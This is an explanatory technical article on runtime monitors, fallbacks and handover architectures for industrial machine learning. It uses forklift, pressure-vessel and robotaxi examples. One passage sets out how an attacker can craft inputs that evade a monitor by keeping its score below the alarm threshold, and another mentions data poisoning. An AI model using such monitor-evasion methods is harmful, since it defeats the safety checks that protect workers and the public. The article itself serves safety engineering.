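*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. A monitor of the operational design domain checks conditions against the stated limits, often with extra sensors. Its rules are usually simple enough for engineers to verify and certify. An out-of-distribution monitor checks only the model's inputs and flags those unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's outputs or internal values for signs of error. On the forklift, it might flag that the network stopped detecting a person for a single frame.

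Many methods published as out-of-distribution detectors use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues class them as monitors of the model's behaviour, because an alarm could mean either that the input is strange or that the network has processed an ordinary input incorrectly. They argue that such monitors should be judged by whether they catch errors.

### An experiment with runways

The researchers built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway.

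The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal approach, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data. The behaviour monitor stored the ranges of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, then rejected detections whose values fell outside them. The table gives percentages of all images.

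| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, and they mostly caught different ones, but they rejected 40.8 per cent of all images to do so. The errors they caught made up 9.7 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many, 8.2 per cent. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate was still 17.7 per cent. The behaviour monitor was the most selective, since 38 per cent of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22 per cent for the domain monitor. The domain monitor's lower figure is more defensible because it is meant to enforce limits beyond which nobody has promised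 that the network works. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

They then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. Under medium defocus blur, the input monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. Medium frosted-glass blur caused errors on 38.6 per cent of images, but the input monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of that error rate, presumably because this blur changed the four properties too little. Under heavy noise, the behaviour monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points of an 81.6 per cent error rate. It reads values from the same network that the noise disrupts, which is a good reason to filter the inputs first.

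### Distance from the training data

A simple way to detect an unfamiliar input is to measure how far it lies from the training data. Checking each reading against its own range isn't enough. Suppose temperature and pressure in the vessel normally rise and fall together, with a correlation *r* of 0.9. If *u* and *v* are their distances from average in standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance *d*, which allows for the correlation, is given by

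d² = (u² + v² − 2ruv) / (1 − r²)

When the temperature and pressure are both two standard deviations above their means, *d* is 2.1, which is unremarkable. When the temperature is two standard deviations above its mean and the pressure is two below, *d* is 8.9, although each reading is within its usual range.

For images, engineers usually measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes just before its final answer. This works only if novel images produce different features from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis method, which measures feature distance, scored an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing would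 score 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random novel input a higher novelty score than a random familiar one.

### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

A classifier normally reports a confidence along with its answer, and it would be convenient to distrust any answer below, say, 90 per cent. With two classes, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where *g* is the gap between the scores for the two classes. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. In many common networks, the scores are made of straight-line pieces, so far from the training data the gap usually keeps growing with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks are almost always highly confident there.

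Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data. Li and colleagues explain that it reflects which of the known classes fits best, so a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. Conversely, a person half hidden by a rack may get a low confidence score even though the training data contained hundreds of such images.

Researchers usually compare detectors by setting each to flag 5 per cent of familiar images and counting the novel ones it misses. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) did this for three compact image classifiers. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence missed 65 to 71 per cent of novel images, and those based on distance to the nearest training examples missed 74 to 78 per cent. The best methods missed 30 to 47 per cent. One method missed 32 and 41 per cent on two of the classifiers but 99 per cent on the third, so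 a supplier can't assume that a detector tested on one classifier will work on another.

Larger models have not solved this. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that the makers of the ImageNet collection had filed under one of its 1,000 classes although they belonged to none. Every combination of model and detector they tried missed at least 51 per cent. The test is unusually hard because these images had already fooled people, and leading methods missed only about a quarter as many on another recent benchmark. But a monitor is most useful for novel things that resemble familiar ones, since a network is likely to confuse the two.

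### Ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. If five networks estimate the chance of a person in the forklift's path at 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.40 and 0.15, the training data probably did not determine the answer for that image. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

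Networks trained on the same images can agree on a wrong answer, which is a common cause failure. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests reducing this risk by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, judge both methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses in operation, though adequate for verification and for low safety integrity levels.

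### Checks against a physical model

The Bureau's technical report also describes comparing measurements with a mathematical model of the equipment. Engineers call the difference a residual. If the vessel held boiling water and steam, its temperature would fix its pressure. An absolute pressure of 8.0 bar would correspond to about 170.4 °C, and 8.5 bar to about 172.9 °C. If the controller's transmitter reads half a bar low, it shows 8.0 bar while the thermometer shows 172.9 °C. Neither reading is unusual, but the residual is half a bar. If the residual normally stays within 0.1 bar, the monitor can raise the alarm at once.

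The residual doesn't show which instrument is wrong, because a thermometer reading 2.5 degrees too high would produce the same residual. A reacting mixture is also harder to model than steam. Where a good model exists, the monitor can also use it to check the controller's outputs. If the model predicts that a proposed feed would take the pressure past 9 bar within ten minutes, the monitor can raise the alarm before the valve moves.

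Engineers can check whether a forklift camera's detections are consistent over time, even though no equation predicts what the camera should show. A person 6 metres away cannot leave the aisle in a thirtieth of a second, so a detection that vanishes that quickly is suspect. This check helps when the network detects someone intermittently, but not when it never detects them.

### Drift tests over a window

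A single dim image means little, but slightly dimmer images over a week may mean that the lamps are failing. Drift tests look for such changes by comparing a window of recent inputs with reference data. For a reading such as image brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of readings below each possible value in the two sets and takes the largest gap. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and with a large reference set, the test raises an alarm when this gap exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of readings in the window. The threshold is 0.19 for 50 images and 0.10 for 200, so a shorter window reacts sooner but only to larger changes. The images should be taken minutes apart so that the readings are close to independent.

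Testing many variables every day produces false alarms even if nothing changes. With 14 independent variables, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by 14, which brings the daily chance back to about 5 per cent but makes small drifts harder to detect.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five detectors on census data over 30 simulated days without drift. One was the population stability index, a common industrial measure that compares how readings fall into ten bins. It gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 readings a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two with 200. This is partly because, with 50 readings, chance alone raises the index to about 0.18 on average, close to the customary alarm limit of 0.2. Singh also reports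 that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list the same number with and without it.

Sequential tests are designed for continuous monitoring. One common type keeps a running score whose expected value stays at or below 1 while nothing has changed. If nothing changes, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the monitor runs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested sequential monitors in 148 cases where the system still fitted its model, with 300 runs of each, and false alarms stayed below the chosen limit in every case. This guarantee requires a correct probabilistic model of normal behaviour, which is more realistic for a vessel than for a camera.

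### Early warning signs inside a robot model

Mahato and Ren looked for signs of coming failure in OpenVLA's internal values. They recorded one layer's values at each step and fitted a linear formula to identify the steps shortly before a failure, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the view. On failed runs of this kind, the formula separated the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. An uncertainty estimate, based on how much the robot's planned movements varied when the image shook slightly, scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing. The formula's score fell to 0.689 when the camera image was displaced instead of covered.

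Despite its high AUROC, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on unaltered images when the alarm threshold was set so that 5 per cent of steps on such images exceeded it. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on unaltered images too.

Mahato and Ren did not test the formula on independent runs. They fitted and evaluated it on the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the results may partly reflect its fit to familiar runs. The failure times came from automatic rules that nobody checked by hand. They also did not test a real robot, a supervisor acting on the warnings or a validated fallback.

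### The false alarm problem

Even a monitor much better than these raises mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are novel, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

Real alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

False alarms: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

Of the 50,900 alarms, 1.9 per cent are real. In general, if a share π of inputs is novel, and the monitor flags a share *s* of the novel inputs and a share *f* of the others, then

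share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one familiar input in 1,050. If it matched the best result from Rozumnyi and colleagues, it would catch at most 490 of the 1,000 novel inputs, and fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

The forklift's camera takes 30 images a second, or a million in just over nine hours, so the monitor would raise about 5,500 alarms an hour. A truck that braked for each one would hardly move. Requiring three flagged images in a row would greatly reduce false alarms if they were independent, because the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 125 in a million. But they may not be independent, since a pallet wrapped in shiny film may set off the monitor in every image until the truck has passed it.

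Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated what false alarms cost in production, using simulated robots that stop and start again after an alarm. One robot failed 13.7 per cent of its tasks. Its monitor watched for a lack of progress and caught 88 per cent of failures, each an average of 87 steps before the time limit. This saved time worth about 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot abandoned a task it would have finished. There were 6.3 successes for every failure, so the monitor broke even at a false alarm rate of

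0.079 / (6.3 × 1.24) = 0.010, or about 1 per cent

One monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.25 per cent, although the researchers had set it to 5 per cent on other data. Another monitor with the same setting reached 26.5 per cent. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save money only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent. The researchers did not show that any real monitor was cheaper than never stopping the two stronger robots. When they weakened a robot so that it failed more often, one monitor saved money in three of six evaluations.

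These costs include only time, and every failure in the simulation was a robot running out of time. If a failure could crush someone, a factory should accept far more false alarms. But operators still have to deal with those alarms, and in the example of a million inputs, they would be right to ignore 98 per cent of them. Singh notes that engineers who get too many alarms begin to ignore them or turn them off. The site then has no effective monitor, though its assurance case may still rely on one.

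### Attacks, harmless novelties, slow drift and late warnings

An attacker can try to make a harmful input look familiar. A printed patch that covers 1 per cent of an image barely changes its overall brightness or saturation, so the input monitor from the runway experiment would probably accept it. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as errors on familiar inputs and leave them to the behaviour monitor. But an attacker who knows the monitor can add it to the search. If *m* is the monitor's score and *t* its alarm threshold, the attacker looks for

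max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ for which m(x + δ) < t

The concealed attacks on water plants worked much like this. A check is harder to defeat if it uses a separate sensor the attacker cannot reach.

A monitor can also reject unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly. Under the heaviest fog in the runway experiment, the network was right on 70.7 per cent of images, but the input monitor rejected 94 per cent of those. The stated domain excluded fog, so rejecting them was arguably correct. In the warehouse, by contrast, the domain allows work clothes of any colour, so a new jacket colour falls within it. Even so, as Hodge and colleagues point out, the safety case gives no assurance about unfamiliar inputs. A site could save such images for later testing and stop the truck only for the kinds of novelty known to cause misses.

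Drift can also be too slow to notice. If dust on the lens removes 0.5 per cent of the contrast each day, a monitor that compares each day's images with the previous day's will detect almost no change, yet after 60 days 26 per cent of the contrast has gone. The monitor needs to compare new images with a fixed reference, such as images from the week of the site test. Monitors that keep learning can come to treat a slow decline as normal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that adjusts its alarm threshold only after successful runs. When the researchers let it adjust after every run, its false alarm rate fell from 8.2 to 0.5 per cent, but the share of failing runs it flagged fell from 94 to 29 per cent. Adjusting only after successful runs is safer, but it requires a person or another system to establish which runs succeeded. Under that rule, the false alarm rate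 also rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when several conditions drifted together.

A raised speed limit leaves the images unchanged, so catching it takes a domain monitor that reads the truck's speed.

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late to act on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed robot runs from many saved points to find the last one from which success was still likely. Of 66 failures by one robot, only 14 had such a point if the robot carried on as before, while 34 had one if it could also use a scripted recovery. In those 34, the last chance typically came at step 64 of 220, but the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Randomly timed alarms were also too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures, so the short time available explains the late warnings as much as the monitors do. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports some improvement,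 with early alarms on 48 per cent of failing runs, compared with 39 per cent for a monitor that had stopped learning.

Ordinary detection scores can hide such delays. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares monitors for learned controllers, found that a detector may separate normal from abnormal readings well and still be slow to cross its alarm threshold. In its technical report, the Bureau therefore asks that a monitor for moving equipment raise the alarm while the equipment can still reach a safe state. If someone in an unfamiliar coat steps out 3.5 metres ahead of the forklift and the network misses them, the monitor has 0.75 seconds, or about 22 images, to raise the alarm, because the truck travels at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop.

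## What a fallback is and how control passes to it

A monitor's alarm helps only if something acts on it. A fallback is the planned action, controller or person that takes over when an AI system fails or cannot be trusted. The forklift's fallback might be an automatic stop, and the vessel's might be an older controller that engineers tuned by hand.

### Four forms of fallback

The simplest fallback is to shut down. For example, a truck brakes or a feed valve closes. This requires no further control decisions, but it also stops production.

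Running at reduced capability keeps the AI system in control but limits the harm it can do. In a dim aisle, the forklift could slow from 2 metres per second to 1. The lower speed helps if the network still detects people but does so late. It helps much less if something covers the lens, because the truck will still hit anyone the network misses, although with less force.

The vessel could instead continue on a conventional controller, which compares the pressure with a target and adjusts the feed by a fixed formula. This controller gets less product out of the vessel, but engineers understand it. The handover can cause trouble if the learned controller was feeding 9 tonnes an hour and the conventional one starts from its own last setting of 6, because the feed suddenly drops by a third. The standby controller should therefore track the actual feed while it waits and start from that value,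 which engineers call bumpless transfer.

Returning to an earlier model version helps when an update caused the problem, but not when the plant has changed, because the old version is probably even further out of date. After a poisoning attack, the site needs a version from before the attack. If someone altered the plant records in March and the site retrained its model every month, the April and May versions are suspect. Engineers must also keep the settings and input-processing code that went with the old model. Restoring all this can take minutes or hours, so something else has to run the plant in the meantime.

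CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds in advance for reverting to non-AI systems, and to update their safety and incident procedures to cover bypassing or replacing the AI system. They also recommend establishing a known good state, so staff can tell when to restore a backup.

### Equipment that must keep working

Some equipment must keep running to stay safe, so its fallback can't be to shut down. In a mine, for example, dangerous gas can build up if the ventilation fans stop. If a learned controller varies the fans' speed to save electricity, its fallback should be to run them at a fixed high speed.

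Sometimes one part of a machine has to keep running while another shuts down. Closing the vessel's feed is safe, but if the reaction inside gives off heat, the cooling must keep running. Suppose the vessel holds 10 tonnes of liquid, each kilogram needs 4 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the reaction releases 200 kilowatts. Without cooling, the temperature rises by

200 / (10,000 × 4) = 0.005 °C per second, or 18 °C per hour

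If the reaction runs away at 6 degrees above its normal temperature, staff have at most 20 minutes to restore the cooling, and less in practice because most reactions speed up as they warm. A technician may still have time to open a valve by hand. If the reaction gave off ten times the heat, staff would have at most two minutes, and the site would need an automatic standby.

Shutting down the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi was not enough to make them safe. In March 2011, the plant's three running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling. A tsunami flooded most of the generators within an hour, and all three cores melted. The accident did not involve AI, but it shows why a fallback for cooling needs a power source that the same event cannot disable.

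### A simpler backup with a switch

The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes three architectures for containing an AI system's failures: a simpler backup with a switch, a supervisor that limits the AI system's outputs, and redundant models with voting.

The best-known backup with a switch is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha described the idea behind it as "using simplicity to control complexity" (Sha, 2001). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with the example of sorting a list. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list, using operations that can rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A short verified program then checks the order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

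Nobody can check a feed setting this way, because the right answer is unknown. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. The steps on the vessel would be as follows.

1. The learned controller proposes a feed.
2. The monitor predicts the vessel's state at the next check if the valve follows that proposal.
3. If the backup could still bring the vessel to a safe state from there, the proposal goes to the valve.
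4. If not, the backup takes over at once.
5. The learned controller regains control only when the vessel is well away from danger.

The switching rule is therefore to hand over while the backup can still reach a safe state. Engineers call the set of states from which it can do so the recoverable region. Suppose the vessel's pressure must stay below 10 bar, and the backup takes half a minute to halt a rise. If the pressure is rising by 1 bar a minute, it climbs another 0.5 bar after the handover, so the backup must take over by 9.5 bar. If the monitor checks every six seconds, the pressure can rise another 0.1 bar between checks, so the monitor should switch at 9.4 bar. At 2 bar a minute, it should switch at 8.8 bar. A single alarm pressure would be too late for fast rises or needlessly early for slow ones.

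*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, in which a small neural network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the estimated edge of the region from which a simple conventional controller can recover. When the index reaches 1, the conventional controller takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, control might keep switching back and forth. In one trial, the network could not keep the pendulum balanced after a strong push, and the conventional controller steadied it before the network resumed control. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time.

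Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out to save computing time. They had little to spare, since the slowest of 10,000 cycles through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. They argued that their estimated region was much smaller than the true one, and no such failure occurred in their experiments. Skipping the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum but not for a pressure vessel.

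The recoverable region is usually hard to calculate. Yang, Islam and colleagues find one with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a system starting in a given set of states stays safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways of deciding when to switch to the backup. The system can check a region or formula that engineers calculated beforehand, which is quick but may be overcautious, or it can try to prove each sequence of commands safe as it runs. Some designs switch to a stored safe sequence if the proof takes too long. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) instead designs backup controllers to keep the equipment safe over the largest possible region, which leaves the main controller more freedom.

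The backup's abilities limit what the main controller may do. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should therefore keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Similarly, the vessel's learned controller might get more product at 9.7 bar, but it should not raise the pressure that far if the conventional controller could not bring it back down in time. The owner gives up some of the AI system's advantage in return for a backup that works.

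### A supervisor that limits outputs

A supervisor leaves the AI system in charge but restricts what it can do. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller can propose anything but only acceptable proposals take effect.

The crudest supervisor is a fixed cap, such as a feed of at most 7.5 tonnes an hour. The Bureau's technical report warns that simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that it only reproduces the limiter's behaviour, which makes it pointless. A fixed cap also doesn't account for the state of the vessel. A feed of 9 tonnes an hour might be harmless at 6 bar but dangerous at 9.5 bar.

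A barrier function solves this by tightening the limit as the danger gets closer. If *p* is the pressure in bar and the vessel must stay below 10, the supervisor could let the pressure rise no faster than

0.5 × (10 − *p*) bar per minute

To enforce this, it needs a model of how the feed affects the pressure. Suppose the pressure is steady at a feed of 7 tonnes an hour and rises by 0.5 bar a minute for each extra tonne an hour.

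| Pressure, bar | Margin to 10 bar | Fastest rise allowed, bar per minute | Highest feed allowed, tonnes per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.5 |

If the learned controller proposes 10 tonnes an hour at 8 bar, the supervisor reduces it to 9. Even if the controller always asks for as much as it can get, the pressure never reaches 10 bar. Starting from 8 bar, after *t* minutes it is at most

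10 − 2e^(−0.5t)

which gives 8.79 bar after one minute and 9.84 after five. This assumes that the supervisor updates the limit continuously. If it calculated the limit at 8 bar and then held it for two minutes, a rise of 1 bar a minute would take the vessel to 10.

The guarantee also depends on the supervisor's model and sensor being accurate. If a partly blocked outlet means the pressure is steady at a flow of 6 tonnes an hour instead of 7, the limits in the table let it climb towards 11 bar. If the supervisor shares the controller's transmitter, and that transmitter reads half a bar low, the true pressure can approach 10.5 bar. The trip would still act in both cases.

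The Bureau's technical report notes that barrier methods tend to be conservative and do not actively steer equipment back towards safety. It therefore suggests using a barrier to decide when to switch to a conventional controller. This combines the supervisor with a backup. On the vessel, the supervisor could trim the feed in ordinary use, and the conventional controller could take over if the pressure kept rising faster than the limit allows.

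### Redundant models with voting

Redundant models do the same task, and a voter combines their outputs. For a number such as the feed, the voter can take the middle value. If three controllers propose 8.0, 8.2 and 14.0 tonnes an hour, the middle value is 8.2, whereas the average would be 10.1.

For a yes-or-no answer, the number of votes the voter requires matters a lot. Suppose three forklift networks each independently miss one person in 1,000.

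| The truck brakes when | People missed |
| --- | --- |
| At least one network detects a person | 1 in a billion |
| At least two do | about 3 in a million |
| All three do | about 3 in 1,000 |

Braking when any one network detects a person misses the fewest people, but it produces up to three times as many false stops as a single network would. Requiring detections from two networks is a common compromise.

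These miss rates assume that the networks fail independently, which similar networks seldom do. If one in ten of the people each network misses is missed by all three, the truck misses at least one person in 10,000 under any of these rules, more than 30 times the rate for two votes out of three with independent networks. Sha's 2001 article questions the widely held belief that diversity makes software robust. The Bureau's technical report would let developers use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures, but a simulation can only include conditions that someone thought of.

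Another option in the technical report is to run the same network three times and vote on the results. This can catch a brief hardware fault but not a mistake by the network, because all three runs would repeat it.

A system with voting still needs a fallback, although according to a note in the technical report, any one of the three architectures is sufficient. If three controllers output 5, 8 and 14 tonnes an hour, the voter can still pick the middle value, but nobody has much reason to trust it, so something else has to take over.

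### How far a truck travels before the fallback stops it

A handover takes time, and a moving truck covers ground in that time. With a tall load, the forklift may have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2, so that the load doesn't slide off. From 2 metres per second, with half a second to react, it needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) = 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 metres

This distance assumes that the network detects the person. If the network misses them and a monitor has to trigger the brake, the truck travels further during the monitor's delay. Suppose the monitor waits for 12 suspicious images in a row to avoid false alarms. At 30 images a second, that adds 0.4 seconds, or 0.8 metres, bringing the stopping distance to 3.13 metres.

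If someone steps out 3 metres ahead, the truck stops in time when the network detects them but not when it relies on the monitor. In that case it would hit the person at about 0.6 metres per second, compared with 2 if it didn't brake. To bring the stopping distance with the monitor back down to 2.33 metres, the owner would have to lower the speed limit to about 1.6 metres per second.

A separate sensor could trigger the brake without waiting for signs that the network is failing. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design for cars called Perception Simplex. A laser scanner and a conventional algorithm look for obstacles and stop the car if its neural network has missed one. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and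 the algorithm's settings.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2 metres on the forklift. Someone lying on the floor, 0.3 metres high, is certain to be detected only within 1 metre. With the same half-second reaction time, the truck could go no faster than about 1.1 metres per second if it must always stop within that distance. The owner can therefore use the formula to set a speed limit that does not depend on the neural network.

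Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues' design has a milder first step, which sends the learned system the limit its plan would break and requests another plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety layer takes over with its own action.

### Stops that were not safe

Some of the best-documented fallback failures involve robotaxis, because regulators and city officials examined them in public. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again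 to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour before it stopped.

The car's fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky choice. The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and a mapping error also contributed to its decision to move. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not track them. The car might have dragged her for 30 metres if a spinning wheel had not made it stop early.

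The car had already stopped and would have done less harm by staying there. Its fallback relied on the same mistaken picture of the scene as its normal driving. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. A forklift that backed into a parking bay after every emergency stop would pose the same risk. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

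Two years later, robotaxis from another company, Waymo, blocked traffic in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that the cars wait for an answer, and that 829 of them had operated in the affected area.

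In its filing, San Francisco cited three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

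Such a fallback can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 remote staff each answer one request a minute. They can handle five requests a minute, but at 30 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait half an hour. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo has since changed its system so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, and cars then don't need to send requests at unlit traffic lights.

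A warehouse could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the lights fail, 40 camera-guided forklifts may all stop at once, some in front of fire exits that people need. Testing one forklift would not reveal this. The owner could mark the areas near exits as no-stopping zones on the forklifts' maps, or give each forklift a second sensor that works in the dark so it can move slowly out of the way.

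### Testing and exercising the fallback

A fallback may stand idle for months, and a fault in it can stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it. Suppose a standby controller develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. If technicians test it once a year and repair what they find, each fault lasts about six months before they discover it. The chance that the controller is out of order when the plant needs it is then about

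0.1 faults per year × 0.5 years = 0.05, or 5 per cent

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4 per cent, provided that they exercise everything the handover depends on.

Such a test should start with a failure the fallback is meant to handle. Pressing the truck's stop button tests the brake but not the monitor or the switch. Engineers can cut the power to the network's computer, delay its outputs or freeze the camera on one image, and then time how long the truck takes to stop. Freezing the camera on an image of an empty aisle is a particularly useful test because the image looks normal, and only the lack of change shows that something is wrong.

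The Bureau's technical report recommends repeating the final on-site test of a stopping function often enough to support a statistical claim. Suppose 20 stops with a full load average 2.33 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the factor in standard statistical tables for 20 measurements is 3.3, and engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of such stops will be shorter than 2.33 + 3.3 × 0.1, or 2.66 metres. This limit would not apply to stops on a wet floor or with worn brakes.

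Testing a handover on a live plant can be dangerous. CISA and its partners advise operators to test first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the production plant. For the vessel, engineers could rehearse hundreds of handovers in simulation, including some that start at the edge of the recoverable region, before trying a few on the real plant from pressures well inside that region. For cooling or ventilation, they can start the standby while the main system is still running, so that a failed test does no harm.

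Regular use also tests the fallback. If the vessel runs on its conventional controller for one shift a month, staff will notice when changes to the plant have made the controller's settings unsuitable. Engineers should repeat the handover tests after each update to the learned controller, because a new version may take the vessel into states that the old one avoided and the conventional controller cannot handle.

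A site also needs to practise what people do after the fallback acts. Cruise had a written incident response plan, but staff did not follow it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". They first classed the crash as minor, and Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors had called the emergency services. Koopman recommends rehearsing such plans periodically. The reports on the crash do not mention any rehearsals.

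## When the fallback is a person

Many plans for industrial AI include "human oversight", which can mean three different jobs: approving each action before it takes effect, supervising the system with the power to intervene, or taking over after it fails. A reader can tell which job is meant by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the job is approval, the action waits, as Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to answer. If it is supervision, the AI system carries on. If it is taking over after a failure, nothing controls the equipment properly until the person acts.

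Approval works for slow decisions. If a model recommends replacing a pump, an engineer can inspect the pump first, and CISA and its partner agencies suggest putting such advice through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. But the vessel's learned controller might adjust the feed every six seconds, or 4,800 times in an eight-hour shift. An operator who had to approve every adjustment would soon press the button without thinking, so the only realistic forms of oversight for this controller are supervision and takeover. The agencies urge caution with systems that control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

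### What a takeover requires

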